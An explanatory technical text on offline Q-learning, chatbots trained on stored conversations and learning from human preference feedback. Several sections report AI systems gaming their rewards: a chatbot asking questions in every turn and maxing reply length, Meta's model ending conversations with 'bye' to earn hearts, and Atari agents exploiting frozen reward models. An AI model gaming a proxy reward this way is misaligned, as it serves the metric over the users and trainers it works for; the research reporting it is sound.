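The proof doesn't extend to random outcomes. The earlier log contains four lucky searches on a low battery, so the constraint permits searching there, and its value still settles at 20. Staying near the data protects against errors from unrecorded actions, but a few misleading records can still produce a false value.

Requiring an exact match to a recorded action is impractical when actions are continuous, so the neural-network version trains a generative model to propose actions similar to those in the data. The method then adjusts each proposal slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It ranges from imitating the data, with one proposal and no adjustment, to ordinary Q-learning, with many proposals and unlimited adjustment.

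The method is also pessimistic about uncertain values. It trains two value networks and gives more weight to the lower of their estimates. Suppose the networks estimate an unfamiliar action at 2 and 8 and a familiar one at 5 and 5. With a weight of 0.75 on the lower estimate, the unfamiliar action is valued at 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5 and the familiar one at 5, so the agent chooses the familiar one. This works only if the two estimates differ. If both networks overrate an action by the same amount, the lower estimate will also be too high.

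Batch-constrained Q-learning was the only method Fujimoto and colleagues tested that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task, though plain imitation did best on the expert data. The constrained method did much better than the demonstrator when trained on 100,000 transitions from an expert that took a random action 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar results on Atari games with data from a single behaviour policy. The existing methods did worse than that policy, and a version of batch-constrained Q-learning did best.

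Conservative Q-learning, from 2020, lowers the estimates themselves. Alongside the usual error, it minimises a penalty for each recorded state and action:

log Σᵦ exp Q(s,b) − Q(s,a), where a is the recorded action

The first term is close to the highest estimate in the state, so the penalty is large when some other action has a higher estimate than the recorded one. Suppose the recorded action has an estimate of 3 and an untried one has an estimate of 5. The penalty is then about 2.1, and training reduces it by lowering the 5 and raising the 3 with equal force. The data provide a target that pulls the recorded action's estimate back towards its proper value, but they provide no target for the untried action, so its estimate stays low.

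Other methods keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, for example by penalising the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Implicit Q-learning estimates the best value from recorded actions alone, instead of taking the maximum over all actions. All these methods give up possible improvements because they cannot distinguish an untried good action from an untried bad one. Ostrovski and colleagues note that most of the theory behind such methods covers only tables and linear models.

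### When an agent's own data don't correct its errors

The experiments on passive learning suggest that an agent should collect at least some of its own data. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) shows that this doesn't always correct errors in the agent's value estimates. Correcting an overrated action by trying it, called corrective feedback in the paper, is reliable when the agent observes the full return, as in a one-step task. With bootstrapping, the agent compares its estimate for a state with a target that depends on another estimate. If that other estimate is wrong, visiting the state more often only brings its value closer to the wrong target.

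Their example is a tree with seven states: a root, two states below it and four at the bottom, where the rewards are. Every episode starts at the root and moves down by one of two branches at each state. An agent that chose at random would visit the root in every episode but each bottom state in only a quarter of them. The values higher up depend on the values at the bottom, which the agent trains on least. If the values are stored in a table, this only slows learning. With function approximation, updates to the frequently visited states also change the estimates at the bottom and can undo what the agent has learned there.

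For a family of problems with 2ᴴ states, the researchers prove that on-policy Q-learning may need a number of rounds that grows at least in proportion to γ⁻ᴴ, if it converges at all. At γ = 0.9, γ⁻ᴴ is about 8 for H = 20 and about 38,000 for H = 100. The result holds even if the agent has access to every transition and its model can represent the optimal values almost perfectly. It also holds when the agent trains on stored data from all its past policies.

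In experiments on small problems where the true values were known, on-policy training sometimes got stuck on poor value estimates. Training on stored data from past policies got stuck less often but was unstable. *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (Robohub, 2020), a summary of this work, adds that in an earlier study Q-learning did best when the data covered all states and actions evenly, which is very different from the data any single policy would produce.

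The remedy, DisCor, keeps the agent's own data but gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. On several simulated robot tasks, its final success rate was about 50% higher than that of the standard method it modified.

This doesn't contradict Ostrovski and colleagues' finding that the passive agent caught up when half its data were its own, because they compared it with the active agent, whose values could also be far from optimal. An agent's own data are most useful for exposing an overrated action whose bad result follows soon after, and less useful for correcting errors that come from rarely visited states many steps later.

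### Whether Q-learning can handle long tasks

In a 2025 post titled *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Berkeley researcher Seohong Park argues that current Q-learning methods do not extend well to problems that need more than about 100 meaningful decisions, even with more data and larger models. Each target contains an error from the next estimate, and these errors accumulate over the length of the task. Park also observes that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, in games such as Go and in language models, did not rely on one-step Q-learning. This observation is weaker evidence, because new data are easy to generate in games and text, so developers have less need of old data. Off-policy learning has worked well on shorter problems, including teaching a four-legged robot to walk in 20 minutes.

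*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument on a simulated combination lock. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The locks had between 256 and 4,096 positions, and the data covered all the actions evenly, so missing data could not explain a failure. The paper compared targets that bootstrap after one step with targets that add up 64 steps of actual rewards before bootstrapping. On the longest lock, information from the end has to pass through about 4,096 updates with one-step targets and about 64 with 64-step targets.

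The one-step method's performance fell faster as the lock grew longer, and its value estimates were much further from the true values. Yet both methods had similar errors relative to their own targets. Training minimises this error, so a developer who watched only that measure would not have seen the problem.

The researchers then tested four standard methods, three based on reinforcement learning and one on imitation, on four difficult simulated robot tasks, including rearranging eight cubes and steering a humanoid through a large maze. They trained on up to a billion transitions, 1,000 times more than usual, and excluded goals that would require actions unlike those in the data. None of the methods could solve all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cube task. Using models up to 35 times larger improved performance on some tasks, but not enough to master them. Adding up several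 steps of rewards before bootstrapping improved performance on many tasks.

The method that did best, SHARSA, combines imitation with SARSA. An imitation model proposes several intermediate goals, a value function trained by SARSA on the recorded behaviour ranks them, and a second imitation model chooses actions to reach the highest-ranked goal. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though no method mastered them all. The researchers acknowledge that one-step Q-learning might still work with much larger networks or different settings.

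Longer targets also have a drawback, because the rewards in them come from actions that the behaviour policy took, including its mistakes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) points out that this makes it unclear which policy's value the agent is learning. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on short segments can make a good and a bad policy indistinguishable, even with unlimited data and no randomness. It presents this as a limit on when shortening the horizon is safe, while acknowledging that shortening it often helps.

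Other work from 2026 keeps Q-learning and aims to repair it. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) uses the fact that an optimal agent must do at least as well on average as the recorded behaviour. This puts limits on the value estimates, and the method adds a penalty when estimates at distant points of a trajectory are inconsistent with them. It improved on both one-step and multi-step targets in simulated movement and manipulation tasks. Because the limits hold only on average, a lucky trajectory can push an estimate too high when outcomes are random. *TQL* (2026) presents a way to keep larger transformers, the type of network behind language models, stable when they estimate values.

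Park's next proposal, in *RL without TD learning* (2025), drops the one-step recursion. For tasks where the agent must reach a goal, it joins an estimate for the first part of a route to an estimate for the second. Each round can double the distance covered, so a 1,000-step route needs at best about 10 rounds instead of 1,000. *GTRL* (2026) combines this approach with ordinary one-step updates.

Developers already use mixtures of these methods on real robots. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of robots that first learn from a fixed dataset of demonstrations, earlier attempts and human-guided exploration of failures, then keep learning as they work. The first stage uses multi-step targets so that information from rare rewards spreads faster. Once the robots are working, people sometimes take over to correct them, and a longer target is more likely to combine the robot's actions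 with the person's.

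## A chatbot trained by Q-learning on old conversations

A chatbot that learns while it talks to the public can pick up offensive language from its users, as a Microsoft chatbot did within 24 hours in 2016. To avoid this, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots by Q-learning on stored conversations before letting people talk to them. Their study, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, was an early attempt to learn from people's natural reactions, such as laughing or writing a long answer, instead of asking them for ratings.

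The researchers built a website where people could chat with more than 40 dialogue models, which had different architectures and were trained on film scripts or Reddit conversations. Over several months they collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. The state is the conversation so far, and each action is the choice of the next word from a vocabulary of 20,000. The behaviour policy is a mixture of these models, and the target policy is a new chatbot that may write quite differently from any of them. Replies could be up to 30 words long, and there are about 10¹²⁹ possible 30-word sequences, so almost every reply the new chatbot could give is missing from the data.

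Training goes through each stored reply word by word. Within a reply, the next state is the same conversation with one more word, and the target contains the network's estimate for the word after that. At the end of a reply, the next state also includes the person's response, and the target uses the estimate for the first word of the chatbot's next reply. The discount factor was only 0.5, so a reward ten words later counted about a thousandth as much, and the chatbots could hardly plan several turns ahead.

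### Turning reactions into rewards

Users could vote individual replies up or down, but they voted too rarely to provide a good training signal. The researchers instead computed a reward from the text of the conversations, as a weighted sum of seven signals.

| Signal | How the researchers measured it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Half a point for a question word in the chatbot's reply, half for a question mark | 16% |
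| Laughter | Number of times "ha" occurs in the user's response | 15% |
| Words elicited | Length of the user's response | 15% |
| Sentiment | Score from a model that predicts which emojis fit the user's text | 14% |
| Change in sentiment | Whether the most positive moment came after the most negative one | 14% |
| Similarity | Closeness in meaning between the user's message and the reply | 14% |
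| Conversation length | Number of turns, discounted for earlier replies | 12% |

The researchers can change a reward like this after the conversations have taken place. They could use the same 14,232 pairs to train one chatbot to elicit laughter and another to elicit long answers, whereas an on-policy method would need new conversations for each. A weakness of the question signal is that it depends only on the chatbot's own words, so a chatbot can collect it in every turn, however the user reacts.

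### Deriving the penalty

Q-learning tends to overrate actions that are missing from its data, and here nearly all of them are. The researchers' remedy uses a pretrained language model, which has learned from a large body of text how likely each word is to come next. Let p(a|s) be the probability that this model chooses word a after conversation s. The new chatbot's policy π should earn reward without moving far from p, so the objective for a whole trajectory τ is to maximise:

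E[ r(τ) ]/c − KL(π‖p)

Here r(τ) is the total reward, and the average is over conversations in which the chatbot follows π. The constant c, which was 2 in the study, sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log π(τ) − log p(τ). The probability of a trajectory is a product of word probabilities, and the probabilities of the user's responses cancel, so the logarithm turns the penalty into a sum with one term for each word the chatbot chooses. The value of choosing a word is then:

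Qπ(s,a) = E Σₜ [ r(sₜ,aₜ)/c + log p(aₜ|sₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ) ], summed from the present word onwards

The first term is the reward, scaled down by c. The second, log p, penalizes unusual language. It is −0.7 for a word that the pretrained model gives a probability of one half, and −9.2 for a word with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The third, −log π, is larger when the chatbot spreads its choices over many words. It discourages the chatbot from always saying the same thing, a common failure in dialogue models.

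Suppose the chatbot chooses one of three replies and the conversation then ends. The pretrained model gives an ordinary reply 70% of the time, a friendly one 29.9% and a garbled one 0.1%. Their estimated rewards are 0, 2 and 6, but the 6 is an error, because nobody has tried the garbled reply. Plain Q-learning will choose the garbled reply every time. With the penalty, the best policy is proportional to p(a|s) exp(r/c), which for c = 2 gives the three replies probabilities of 46%, 53% and 1.3%. The garbled reply would need an estimated reward of about 13 to become as likely as the ordinary one.

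For longer conversations, one version of the method learns a function Ψ that combines reward, language probability and future value:

Ψ(s,a) = r(s,a)/c + log p(a|s) + γ log Σᵦ exp Ψ(s′,b)

The chatbot then chooses each word with probability proportional to exp Ψ(s,a). The last term replaces the maximum in Q-learning with a soft maximum, to which unlikely words contribute little. In the example, an ordinary maximum over the scaled rewards would pass a value of 3 back to the previous state, entirely because of the error, while the soft maximum passes back 0.43.

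The researchers added a second safeguard against high estimates. They computed each target five times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time, and used the lowest result.

### What people thought of the chatbots

In the live test, 90 crowd workers chatted with the trained models for at least three turns each and gave 718 ratings. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, so a total could range from 5 to 35. Plain batch Q-learning scored 11.91 and the best KL-controlled variant scored 14.67. The five average ratings printed for plain Q-learning add up to 10.92, so one of those figures is probably a misprint. Either total is lower than that of every KL-controlled variant.

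The chatbot trained with plain Q-learning exploited the weakness in the reward. It asked a question in every turn and made every reply 30 words long, the maximum allowed, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". The KL-controlled chatbots wrote more natural sentences and became noticeably more cheerful and polite, presumably because people had responded well to such replies in the stored conversations.

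The researchers also tested a version of batch-constrained Q-learning, which samples words from the pretrained model and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It scored only 10.58 and had the lowest fluency rating. The value network had learned without any penalty, and the researchers think its estimates for ordinary language had become unrealistic. The method therefore picked implausible words, and its replies were varied but close to random. The researchers also left out the step that adjusts each proposed action, which doesn't apply to words, so this was not a full test of the original method.

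According to a footnote, the trained chatbots elicited more of the rewarded reactions than the pretrained model but did not get better quality ratings. The follow-up by Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, gives figures for this comparison. It used 45,179 pairs, from which the researchers had removed profanities and invalid messages. Eighty workers gave 600 ratings after at least six turns with each chatbot.

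| Chatbot | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | not given | 16.03 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| Plain batch Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Plain, with the lowest of several estimates | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| KL penalty added to Q-learning | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| KL penalty with the soft maximum | 14.67 | 11.30 |

The penalty again produced a large improvement over plain Q-learning, but people preferred the pretrained model, which had not learned from their reactions. The 95% confidence intervals for the pretrained model and the best KL-controlled chatbot don't overlap. However, both KL-controlled chatbots elicited more of the rewarded reactions than the pretrained model did.

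The largest gap was in diversity, where the pretrained model scored 4.05 and the two KL-controlled chatbots scored 2.65 and 2.30. Both chatbots repeated themselves, despite the term that encourages varied choices. That term acts on each word choice within a conversation, so it may do little to stop a chatbot from giving similar replies to different people. The researchers suggest that the small dataset led the chatbots to concentrate on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards.

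### What the penalty cannot fix

The KL penalty limits the damage from false estimates for unseen replies by making the chatbot less likely to give replies that are improbable under the pretrained model. It doesn't check whether the estimates are right, so it also holds back good replies that are unusual. Because the penalty depends on how likely a reply is rather than how harmful, it does nothing to discourage insults if the pretrained model often uses them.

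The penalty cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. Suppose that, in the example with three replies, the friendly reply does earn a reward of 2 but leaves users less satisfied than the ordinary one. The data cover the friendly reply well and its value estimate is correct, yet its share will still rise from 30% to 53%. A stronger penalty would reduce the shift, but only by making the chatbot learn less from every reward, including those that measure the right thing.

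Both studies contain evidence of this problem. In the 2019 study's ten best conversations with each chatbot, the variant that elicited the most reward was not the one with the highest ratings. In 2020 the researchers trained eight chatbots with the same penalty but a different reward for each, and their total ratings ranged from 12.05 to 15.48. The highest total came from a reward for avoiding repetition, which doesn't depend on the user's reaction. Rewarding positive sentiment in the user gave 14.40, and rewarding it in the chatbot's words gave the lowest total. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but no reward produced a total above the pretrained model's.

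Before the second round of training, the researchers compared about 30 possible rewards with the votes users gave. Only some of the rewards were higher for replies with positive votes. Conversation length, one of the seven signals used in 2019, was not one of them. A long conversation can mean that the user is enjoying it or that the chatbot hasn't understood.

### Reactions as rewards at a larger scale

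Commercial chatbots have far more users, which helps when reactions are rare but not when they are ambiguous. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama language model, giving this prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, and a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Each model trained on the best of several replies it had just generated, so this was not Q-learning, but the reward had the same weakness as in the earlier studies.

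In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the highest weight raised the number of hearts by 28%. The model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also began to end conversations for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye in every turn. People tend to give hearts when a conversation is ending, so in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. Meta's model also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, whereas the 2019 chatbots asked too many questions because their reward favored them.

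A KL penalty does little to prevent such a change, because "bye" is a normal word. If the increase from 0.72% to 2.8% is spread evenly over conversations and nothing else changes, it adds only about 0.02 to the KL divergence. Always giving the garbled reply in the earlier example would add 6.9. Han and colleagues found that a lower weight on hearts worked better. With a weight of 0.1, hearts still rose by 9.7%, helpfulness fell by 4%, and the model did not say goodbye repeatedly. They suggest counting the predicted hearts only for replies that also score well on helpfulness.

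Written reactions contain more information than a heart, but they are not always easier to learn from. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used two large collections of stored chats to try training on the content of users' reactions, such as a request for clarification, as well as on whether the reactions were positive. This helped on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clearer improvements from training on stored conversations and users' written feedback, especially when the improvements are measured for individual users. It proposes that a deployed model should next learn continually from its own conversations, which would remove the chance to test each new version before people use it.

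Researchers still use simple reward signals like those from 2019. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the reward comes from sentiment keywords in the user's next message and from whether the message stays on topic. The system uses this reward to update a numerical profile of each user, and uses the profile to choose which stored preferences to retrieve.

### Q-learning in language models today

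A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and converts these scores into probabilities. Q-learning also gives every action a score. Several recent methods therefore treat the logits as action values, so one network serves as both the policy and the value function.

*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) starts from an equation that, after dividing by the penalty strength, is the same as the one for Ψ above. It then makes two changes. The first is to learn how far the new logits should differ from the pretrained ones. If all rewards are zero, the pretrained model is already the best policy and training should leave it unchanged. But its logits generally don't satisfy the equation, because adding the same number to every logit in a state changes the values without changing the probabilities.

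The second change carries a reward at the end of a response back to its beginning faster than one-step updates do. ShiQ compares the value of the state at each token with the total reward of everything that follows. Such long targets usually need importance weights when another policy wrote the response, but the KL penalty makes these unnecessary. Under the best policy, responses with more reward are more likely relative to the pretrained model, so that r/c minus log(π/p) is the same for every response. In the example with three replies, it is 0.43 for the common, the friendly and the garbled reply. The equation can therefore be checked on any response, whichever policy wrote it.

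The proof that ShiQ finds the best policy requires the data to include every response that the pretrained model could give. Language models give almost every token at least a tiny probability, so no real dataset can meet this condition. In tests with 7-billion-parameter models, ShiQ roughly matched a leading offline method on single replies and did better than its competitors on tasks that required calling software functions over several turns. Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a reliable reward model, "a condition rarely met in practice", and that it has no specific protection against flaws in a learned reward.

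Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, use the same relationship in the other direction. If the best policy is proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(Q/τ), where π_ref is the model before this training and τ is the strength of the penalty, then:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + τ log[ π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ]

The network separately estimates V(s), the value of the state. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to choose a token, that token's value is 0.69τ above V(s). Training the values therefore changes the policy directly. Despite its name, the method is on-policy, because it trains only on responses the current model has just generated.

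Brown and colleagues compared the Q-learning method with proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a standard method that raises the probability of tokens that turn out better than expected. They proved that its updates match those of a modified form of PPO. With models of about a billion parameters, both methods earned similar rewards for writing summaries and replies. A language model acting as judge usually preferred the responses from the Q-learning method, but the comparison covered only 32 prompts per task at each penalty strength. They left training on stored data to future work.

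Other methods apply the Bellman equation to a whole response. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) adds up the errors for all the tokens and minimises the square of the total, so it needs only one reward for the finished response. Li (2026), in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, combined this with a comparison between several attempts at the same problem. On a task where the model combines numbers to reach a target, the model trained this way solved 84% of problems within 16 attempts, 10 percentage points more than with a standard policy-gradient method. Li also relabelled failed attempts as correct solutions for the number they did reach, which raised success on the first attempt from 56% to 64%. These results come from a single task, and a program can check its answers, so the reward is much more reliable than a count of laughs or hearts.

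Stored chats usually contain only one reply to each message. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that treating the whole response as one action in practice requires several responses to the same prompt, while a token-level version of the method can avoid this. For offline training on conversations with several turns, *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still uses Implicit Language Q-Learning, a method from 2022. This method learns values from the stored conversations and then raises the probability of actions whose value is above the average for their state.

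Most developers don't use Q-learning for language models. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), training is almost entirely on-policy, and the usual methods have no value function. They generate several responses to a prompt and compare their rewards, which takes little compute and saves the memory that a second large network would need. Off-policy training can compete on some tasks. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports equal or better results than a standard on-policy method in mathematics and programming, and names off-policy value functions as a next step. Saving compute is also a weaker reason to train on-policy when the rewards come from conversations with people, because a model can generate another hundred replies to an old message in seconds, but nobody has reacted to them.

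## Human judgements collected on early behaviour

People can often tell which of two attempts at a task is better even if they couldn't write down a reward for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such choices to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The agents never saw the game's score or the robot task's usual reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do one backflip after another from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

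Training is a loop in which the agent acts and learns from the rewards that a reward model predicts. The system shows a person pairs of clips from the agent's trajectories, each clip one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, marks the two as equal, or skips the pair as impossible to compare. The reward model then trains on all the comparisons so far, and the agent continues learning from the updated predictions.

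The reward model gives a number for every step of a clip, but the person supplies only a choice. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues assume that the chance of choosing a clip depends exponentially on its total predicted reward:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of predicted rewards over the two clips. Totals of 2 and 1 give the first clip a 73% chance of being picked. If the person picks the second clip, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. Totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so comparisons between clips of equal length can show how much better one is than the other but not how good either is. The researchers also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

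Training agents with a reward model takes little human time because the model can score any amount of new behaviour. In the eight robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model predicted the reward for the rest.

### When the comparisons stop early

Comparisons normally continue throughout training, though they become less frequent. Christiano and colleagues also tested a version with the same number of comparisons, all taken from the beginning of training. A program that knew the true reward made the choices, so human error played no part. The agents did poorly, and some behaved bizarrely. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to very long rallies that repeated the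 same sequence of moves.

The researchers explain that the agent's behaviour changes during training, so a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses most points, so early clips presumably contain many examples of losing a point and few of scoring.

The Pong agents used A2C, an on-policy method, so they were learning the value of their own current behaviour. This didn't protect them from outdated data, because their rewards came from a model fitted to human judgements of older behaviour. A reward model's training data also come from a behaviour policy, which can differ from the agent's current policy even when the agent learns on-policy.

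Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran a similar test with an off-policy agent, a version of DQN that started by imitating a person's play and then learned from both the person's steps and up to a million stored steps of its own. The stored steps contained no rewards. The current reward model computed the rewards for each batch when the agent trained on it, so old experience stayed usable after the reward model changed.

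After successful training runs on nine games, the researchers froze the fully trained reward models and used each one to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated.

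The 6,800 comparisons used to train the frozen reward models covered a whole training run, including the later stages when the agent played well. But they showed the behaviour of a different agent from the one later trained on the frozen models. When the first agent began to exploit a flaw in the reward model, clips of this behaviour soon appeared among the comparisons, and people's judgements of them could correct the model. The new agent could find other flaws, and nobody was judging its clips.

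Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. When comparisons continued, the agent's performance sometimes dropped while its predicted reward rose, but it recovered. When real people provided the labels, new ones arrived about every six hours. In that time the agent took about 1.2 million steps, or 22 hours of play at normal speed. Exploiting the reward model for that long matters little in a simulated game but could do a lot of damage if the agent were controlling a physical machine.

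The two studies also let us compare on-policy and off-policy agents that learned from people's choices without demonstrations, and neither kind was clearly better. The off-policy agent scored higher in Breakout (100 to 20) and Enduro (1,600 to 0), the on-policy agent scored higher in Beamrider (10,000 to 3,000) and Q*bert (13,000 to 5,800), and the two were almost level in Pong. This is only a rough comparison, because the off-policy agent learned from 6,800 choices and the on-policy agent from 5,500.

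Continuing to collect judgements doesn't help if they favour the wrong behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, a person marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive, although the game's score doesn't penalise death. In Pong and Breakout, people prioritised hitting the ball over scoring, so the agents sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit when play restarted.

### How a small average error becomes a large one

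A reward model can be accurate on its training data and badly wrong about a new policy. Let r(s,a) be the reward that would match people's judgements and r̂(s,a) the model's prediction, after removing any constant difference between the two. Let d(s,a) be the share of the data in which the agent takes action a in state s, and dπ(s,a) the share of the new policy's time that it spends doing so. The average error under the new policy is:

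Σ dπ |r̂ − r| = Σ d × (dπ/d) × |r̂ − r| ≤ C × Σ d |r̂ − r|, where C is the largest value of dπ/d

The first step multiplies and divides by d, as in importance weighting, and the second replaces each ratio with the largest one. The error under the new policy is therefore at most the average error on the data times the largest ratio of visit frequencies. If the new policy does something that never occurs in the data, that ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

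Suppose a reward model is wrong by 10 in one state, which makes up 0.1% of the data, and makes no errors elsewhere. Its average error on the data is 0.001 × 10, or 0.01. If a new policy spends half its time in that state, the model misjudges the policy's average reward by 0.5 × 10, or 5. The largest ratio of the policy's time in a state to that state's share of the data is 0.5/0.001 = 500, and 500 × 0.01 is also 5, so the error is as large as the bound allows.

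A model that was wrong by 0.01 everywhere would have the same average error on the data but would misjudge every policy by only 0.01. Testing on more data from the old policy would give both models the same average error. Rare cases are also easy to miss when comparisons are scarce. A set of 5,500 comparisons contains 11,000 clips, and 0.1% of those is only 11 clips.

Training makes the problem worse when the predicted reward is too high. If the model overestimates the reward in the rare state by 10, a policy that maximises predicted reward will tend to go there and stay as long as it can. If the model underestimates the reward by 10, the policy will avoid the state, so the agent misses a good option and nobody sees a clip that would reveal the mistake.

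The KL penalty in the chatbot studies limits how far a policy can move on average, rather than the largest ratio. If one state's share rises 500-fold, from 0.1% to 50%, and all the others shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is only about 2.8.

### Trainers who judge improvement

The bound assumes that a person would always judge the same behaviour the same way. Some of the earliest methods for training agents with human feedback also relied on this assumption. In one of them, *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008), a person watches the agent and gives it positive or negative ratings as it acts. The agent learns to predict the rating for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. In Tetris, TAMER agents cleared more than 50 lines on average by their third game.

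TAMER doesn't add up future ratings as Q-learning adds up future rewards. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the rating itself shows how good the action is. If ratings are a fixed property of the state and action, the agent can learn from any of them, no matter how old they are or which policy produced the behaviour. But Knox and Stone suspected that ratings change, because a trainer will probably expect more from an agent as it improves, though they had not tested this.

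MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested it by asking online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain squares. After each step, the workers rated its move on a scale from −50 to 50. The punishments marked on the scale were scolding and a mild electric shock, and the rewards were praise and treats. Each worker saw three attempts. In the last, every dog took the same detour, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. Only the first two attempts differed. Their ratings of the first step of the final attempt were:

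| The dog's first two attempts | Average rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the forbidden squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if it was an improvement and punish it if not. The rating after bad attempts differed significantly from the other two ratings, which did not differ significantly from each other. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less praise as training goes on, but those trainers may have grown tired. Tiredness does not explain this result well, because the ratings had opposite signs after the same number of attempts. The dog ignored all its ratings, so the change did not depend on the dog influencing its trainer.

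MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the agent currently does in that state:

Aπ(s,a) = Qπ(s,a) − Vπ(s), where Vπ(s) = Σᵦ π(b|s) Qπ(s,b)

The can-collecting robot shows how an action's advantage changes during training. For a careless robot that always searches, the value of a low battery is 6.25. Waiting once would be worth 6.63, an advantage of about +0.38. Once the robot has learned to recharge, the value of a low battery is 12.41 and waiting is worth 12.17, so the advantage of waiting is −0.24. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage would praise waiting early in training and criticise it later. Praise for recharging would fade from 1.63 to zero as recharging became the robot's normal behaviour.

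Old ratings become misleading as the robot's policy changes, because each one measures improvement over the policy the robot had at the time. Suppose a log contains a rating of 0.38 for waiting, given when the robot was careless, and a rating of 0 for recharging, given after it had become competent. Both ratings were correct when the trainer gave them, but a method that treats them as fixed scores will rank waiting above recharging.

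The advantage matches the workers' ratings only roughly. When the dog has already taken the same detour twice, taking it again is no change, so the advantage should be zero, but the workers gave this case the lowest average rating of the three. They had been told that the dog should be as fast as possible, so they may have judged it partly against that goal and partly against its earlier attempts.

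Comparisons avoid some of the problem because the preference formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' scores, so a standard applied equally to both cancels out. But which option is better can also depend on what the agent will do next. When the battery is high, the careless robot does better to wait, while the optimal robot does better to search. A person who takes the robot's later behaviour into account could therefore reasonably change their preference during training. Christiano's and Ibarz's teams told their contractors to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, which should reduce this effect.

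### An on-policy method for changing feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, for feedback that depends on current behaviour. It has no reward model. The agent takes an action, the trainer gives a rating f, and the agent adjusts the parameters θ of its policy:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

The term ∇π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that most increases the probability of the action. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative rating makes it less likely, and a rating of zero changes nothing. Dividing by π(a|s) corrects for the agent receiving more ratings for actions it takes often. If it takes one action nine times as often as another, each of the common action's updates has a ninth of the weight. The correction works only if the actions come from the current policy, so COACH is an on-policy method.

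If the ratings equal the advantage under the current policy, the agent moves towards a policy that no small change would improve. However, trainers cannot see the policy and have to estimate it by watching the agent. They also react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so the version for real robots applies each rating to a slightly earlier action and, with less weight, to the actions before that one. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* proves that E-COACH, a 2021 variant, converges under advantage feedback.

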